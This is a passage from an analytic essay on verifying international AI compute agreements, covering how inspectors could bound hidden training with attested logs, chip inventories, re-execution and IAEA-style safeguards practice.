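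### How much training could the month contain?

The operator declared 684,000 GPU-hours of inference and 36,000 of training. If the labels are the only evidence, the true amount of training on the listed chips could be anywhere from 0 to 720,000 GPU-hours. It could be zero because the operator might have declared training that never happened, for example to explain a rhythm in the building's power draw. The labels put no limit on the amount of training on chips that the log does not list.

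The inspector can set a ceiling on training by confirming that the data center contains these 1,000 GPUs and no others. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure that none leave. In this example, they would also have to watch for chips coming in. Once the inventory is certain, the data center can have done at most 720,000 GPU-hours of training in the month.

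A count in one building does not cover the rest of the country. Because few companies make advanced chips, Scher and Thiergart recommend following chips through the supply chain rather than hoping to detect secret data centers. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centers. It would have to include chips made before the agreement, since a country could otherwise stockpile them and build an unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of computing to escape any such system, but they think the system could still govern the most powerful models.

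Next, the inspector re-runs a random sample of the declared inference and uses it to estimate how many GPU-hours all the declared inference needed. Suppose the estimate supports 600,000 GPU-hours of inference. At most 120,000 GPU-hours then remain for training, including the 36,000 that the operator declared. At the rate used earlier, 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, 120,000 GPU-hours is about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP.

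| What the inspector has established | Most training possible | FLOP at 40 percent utilization | FLOP at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attested log only | 720,000 GPU-hours on the listed chips, no limit on others | 1.0 × 10^24 on the listed chips | 2.6 × 10^24 on the listed chips |
| Also a confirmed inventory | 720,000 GPU-hours in the data center | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Also 600,000 GPU-hours of inference | 120,000 GPU-hours in the data center | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.3 × 10^23 |

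By this estimate, the remaining hours this month are too few for a run of 10^24 FLOP, which the draft treaty prohibits, even at peak speed. The inspector can also calculate how wrong the estimate would have to be for such a run to fit. At the treaty's rate for H100 chips, the run needs about 280,000 GPU-hours, so the inspector would have to have credited at least 160,000 hours too many to inference, more than a quarter of the 600,000 credited. An error of that size is possible, given how much utilization varies.

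The margin disappears if the same number of hours is left over every month, because an operator could save the weights and continue training from them the next month. A prohibited run could then be complete in the third month at the treaty's rate, or in the sixth at 40 percent utilization.

The evidence is also too weak for the treaty's lower threshold. Training above 10^22 FLOP needs approval, and a run of that size takes only about 2,800 GPU-hours at the treaty's rate. The 84,000 hours that the operator declared as inference but re-execution did not support could hide a run about 30 times that size. To rule out an unapproved run, the inspector would have to account for about 99.6 percent of the month's GPU-hours. The same log and checks can therefore be good evidence of compliance with a ban on very large runs but poor evidence for a licensing rule that covers medium-sized ones.

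### Why power readings do not give a simple ceiling

Kimpson and colleagues' results on power readings do not simply carry over to this cluster, for several reasons, so we can't use them directly to reduce the remaining 120,000 hours further. They express the computation that power readings can't rule out as β, a share of a chip's capacity. As an illustration only, multiplying the month's 720,000 GPU-hours by two of their values, 0.41 and 0.059, gives about 295,000 and 42,000 GPU-hours of capacity.

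The value of 0.41 comes from an experiment on a GPU whose declared work used about 22 percent of capacity, and an operator may be able to hide more. The value of 0.059 is an upper bound only if all the conditions described earlier hold.

The units also differ. β counts hours at the chip's peak speed, while the GPUs in the example reach 40 percent of it. At that rate, the operations in 295,000 peak-speed hours would take about 738,000 hours, more than the GPUs have in the month.

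Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the operator of a whole data center can choose how to spread the declared work over many chips, and each choice gives a different limit. A meter on the building's supply would also include the power used for cooling, which adds uncertainty.

Finally, β takes the declared work as given, so the inspector could use it only after re-execution has established how much of the declared inference is real.

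### Why a possibly false record is still useful

An inspector may want the log even if it could be false, because it commits the operator to one account of the month. The operator has to choose that account in November, before knowing what evidence the inspector will find.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the operator could tell ten different false stories about job 48213, and each has a 20 percent chance of fitting whatever evidence turns up. If the operator can wait for the evidence before it speaks, at least one story will fit with probability

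1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89,

assuming that the stories succeed or fail independently. If the operator had to put one story in the log in November, the probability is 0.2.

Recording an operator's claim about a workload helps only if later evidence can contradict it. The label "inference" rules out very little, but an entry that also gives the model's hash, the number of users and the expected number of tokens per day rules out a great deal. So it makes sense for the inspector to ask for these details even if nobody can check them at the time. An honest operator can mostly copy them from its own systems, while a dishonest one has to invent more facts and keep them consistent.

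Other checks also need something to compare their results with. Without a declaration, an unusual reading from Kimpson's current probe would not be evidence of anything in particular.

An agreement could also make a false log entry a violation in itself. Baker and colleagues note that an operator might refuse to cooperate rather than let an inspector find a violation, and that an agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation. If false entries were treated the same way, the inspector would no longer have to prove that job 48213 trained a prohibited model, only that it was not the chatbot declared in the log. That is much easier when the evidence shows only that something other than the declared work ran.

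Such a rule needs to allow for some honest mistakes, like a label copied from an old script. The agreement could let operators add corrections within a few days. A correction added only after the inspector has asked about the job should count for less.

### How nuclear inspectors use declarations

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with declarations that may be false for decades. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the agency, whose inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. In a report to its governing board, the IAEA (2013) described its right and obligation to verify both the correctness and the completeness of these declarations. Correctness roughly corresponds to whether job 48213 was inference, and completeness to whether anything else ran.

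The IAEA's web page *Verification and other safeguards activities* compares nuclear safeguards inspections to a bank audit. Inspectors compare a facility's books with what the country reported, then verify that the material is there by counting and weighing items, measuring their radiation and sending samples to a laboratory. An inspector who only checked the signatures on a scheduler log would have examined the books but not the workloads they describe.

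The rest of the audit is harder for computing than for uranium. Uranium that was in a store in November is normally still somewhere in December, and an inspector can weigh it then. The inspector can also count chips in December, but can learn what they did in November only if somebody had already installed an instrument or required the operator to keep the data for re-execution.

The agency expects some records to be false. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) lists methods that a country might use to conceal a diversion of nuclear material. They include

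- overstating how much material left a facility, or understating how much arrived;
- presenting false operating data;
- borrowing material from another facility for the duration of an inspection;
- replacing missing items with dummies.

An operator could also fool an inspector who counts GPUs by bringing in chips from another site for the day or putting empty cases in the racks. Confirming an inventory therefore requires serial numbers, cameras or simultaneous inspections of several sites.

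Some nuclear facilities also make what the agency calls mailbox declarations, which resemble an attested log. The operator sends data about its work to a secure electronic mailbox almost as soon as the work happens. A fuel factory might report its deliveries, production and shipments every day. Inspectors can then arrive at short notice and compare the latest declaration with what they find, so the operator has to commit to its figures without knowing whether anyone will come.

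A data center inspector could do the same. The inspector would receive the log every day and, on a random morning, choose one of the running jobs, measure the current its GPUs draw and ask for that hour's conversations. Job 48213 runs for ten days, so the inspector could check for a false label on any of them.

### From an inconsistency to an inquiry

The IAEA glossary defines a discrepancy as an inconsistency within an operator's records, between those records and the country's reports, or between either of these and what inspectors observe. It defines an anomaly as an unusual condition that might result from diversion, or a problem that keeps the agency from reaching a conclusion. Examples include a refusal of access, signs of tampering with the agency's equipment, and a significant departure from the agreed system of records. In this system, bad record-keeping is grounds for an inquiry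 even if no material is missing.

*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report from an American program that supports the agency, says that anomalies and discrepancies normally have innocent causes. Inspectors follow them up to find out which matter. According to the glossary, a discrepancy that nobody can explain may lead to a finding that declared material is missing.

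Checks on AI workloads would turn up many inconsistencies that don't prove hidden training took place. For example, the electrical current might not look like a chatbot's, a stored conversation might be missing, or a server might have more GPUs than the log lists. An agreement would have to state what the inspector may do next, such as re-run more of the job, open the server or question the staff. Without such rights, the operator can leave an inconsistency unexplained, and its commitment loses much of its value.

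### Declared material and all material

The IAEA learned in Iraq that checking declarations has limits. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), it uncovered Iraq's covert nuclear weapons program in 1991, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that safeguards should verify that declarations are complete as well as correct. Until then, inspectors had focused mainly on nuclear material at declared sites, according to the IAEA glossary. The discovery of undeclared material and activities in several countries led to the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

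Even with these powers, completeness remains difficult to verify. An article in the IAEA's bulletin concludes that the agency can't deal with the problem effectively without a high level of cooperation from the country concerned. This suggests that completeness would also be the harder part to verify for AI chips, where no comparable inspections exist yet.

The IAEA limits its conclusions to what its evidence supports. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 137 countries had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities" in 2024. For another 61, it drew that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material.

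An inspector of data centers could adopt the same practice. Re-execution could support the conclusion that all the declared inference the inspector checked was in fact inference. Concluding that no chips in the country were used for undeclared training would need far more evidence, and a report should clearly distinguish the two conclusions.

### Asking the people who were there

Employees know things that logs don't record. According to Baker and colleagues, whistleblower programs and interviews can cover all four subgoals, including the search for hidden clusters, which no scheduler log can directly help with. They are relatively simple and have precedents, so governments could introduce them while the technical methods are still being developed.

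Researchers disagree about how well whistleblower programs and interviews would work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on the accomplices. Nobody has tested either method on a secret AI project. Their effectiveness probably differs between countries, because an employee who reports a company to a foreign inspector takes a much greater risk if the government is part of the scheme.

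A log makes both methods more useful. An employee who knows that job 48213 trained a model can report the job number without smuggling out code or weights, and the inspector can then re-run that job instead of a random one. If only a few people knew what the job did, singling it out could expose the employee. The inspector could protect them by checking it among several jobs that appear to be randomly drawn. Baker and colleagues also suggest keeping whistleblower reports narrow in scope and out of public view, which would make such programs easier for companies with trade secrets to accept.

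If the inspector interviews a technician who replaces broken GPUs, the technician may know about job 48213 only from the scheduler, and would then honestly repeat the false label. The inspector learns more from people whose own work depended on the job, such as the engineers who were on call when the chatbot failed. An operator can coach a few of them, but coaching is harder if the inspector picks jobs at random from hundreds of entries and asks about them the same day.

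Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse it. Comparing people's answers with a log that nobody could rewrite needs no new technology.

### Could a signed log inspire too much trust?

A critic could accept all of this and still oppose attested logs, because few of the officials who read an inspection report will know what attestation covers. If they read that "a cryptographically attested log shows 95 percent inference", many will conclude that the cryptography confirmed the 95 percent. They might then see less need for meters, visits and re-execution, which cost money and annoy the operator. An ordinary spreadsheet from the operator would contain the same labels, but officials would know to doubt it. In the worst case, a government that believes a cheating rival's log limits its own AI development and falls behind.

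This is a serious objection, but the inspector can reduce the problem by keeping recorded figures separate from confirmed ones. The IAEA already does this with its book inventory statements, which it sends to countries twice a year to show how much nuclear material they should have based on their own reports. According to the glossary, these statements "do not imply verification by the IAEA of the data contained therein."

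For the cluster of 1,000 GPUs, a report in this style would read:

| Item | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Inference, according to the operator | 684,000 |
| Inference, supported by re-execution | 600,000 |
| Training, according to the operator | 36,000 |
| Hours that may have been training | up to 120,000 |

The logging program could also record the source of every field. It would write "assigned by the scheduler" next to the GPU count and "entered by the user" next to the label. The approved code would determine these notes, so the operator couldn't change them. A reader who saw only an extract from the log would still know that the label "inference" came from the operator.

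Careful wording will not help if a government wants to believe the log, perhaps because the alternative is to reopen a difficult negotiation. The objection is therefore strongest against an agreement that provides only for an attested log. The operator would still be committed to its account, but the inspector would have few ways to find evidence against it, and the signatures would make the unchecked labels look more reliable than they are.
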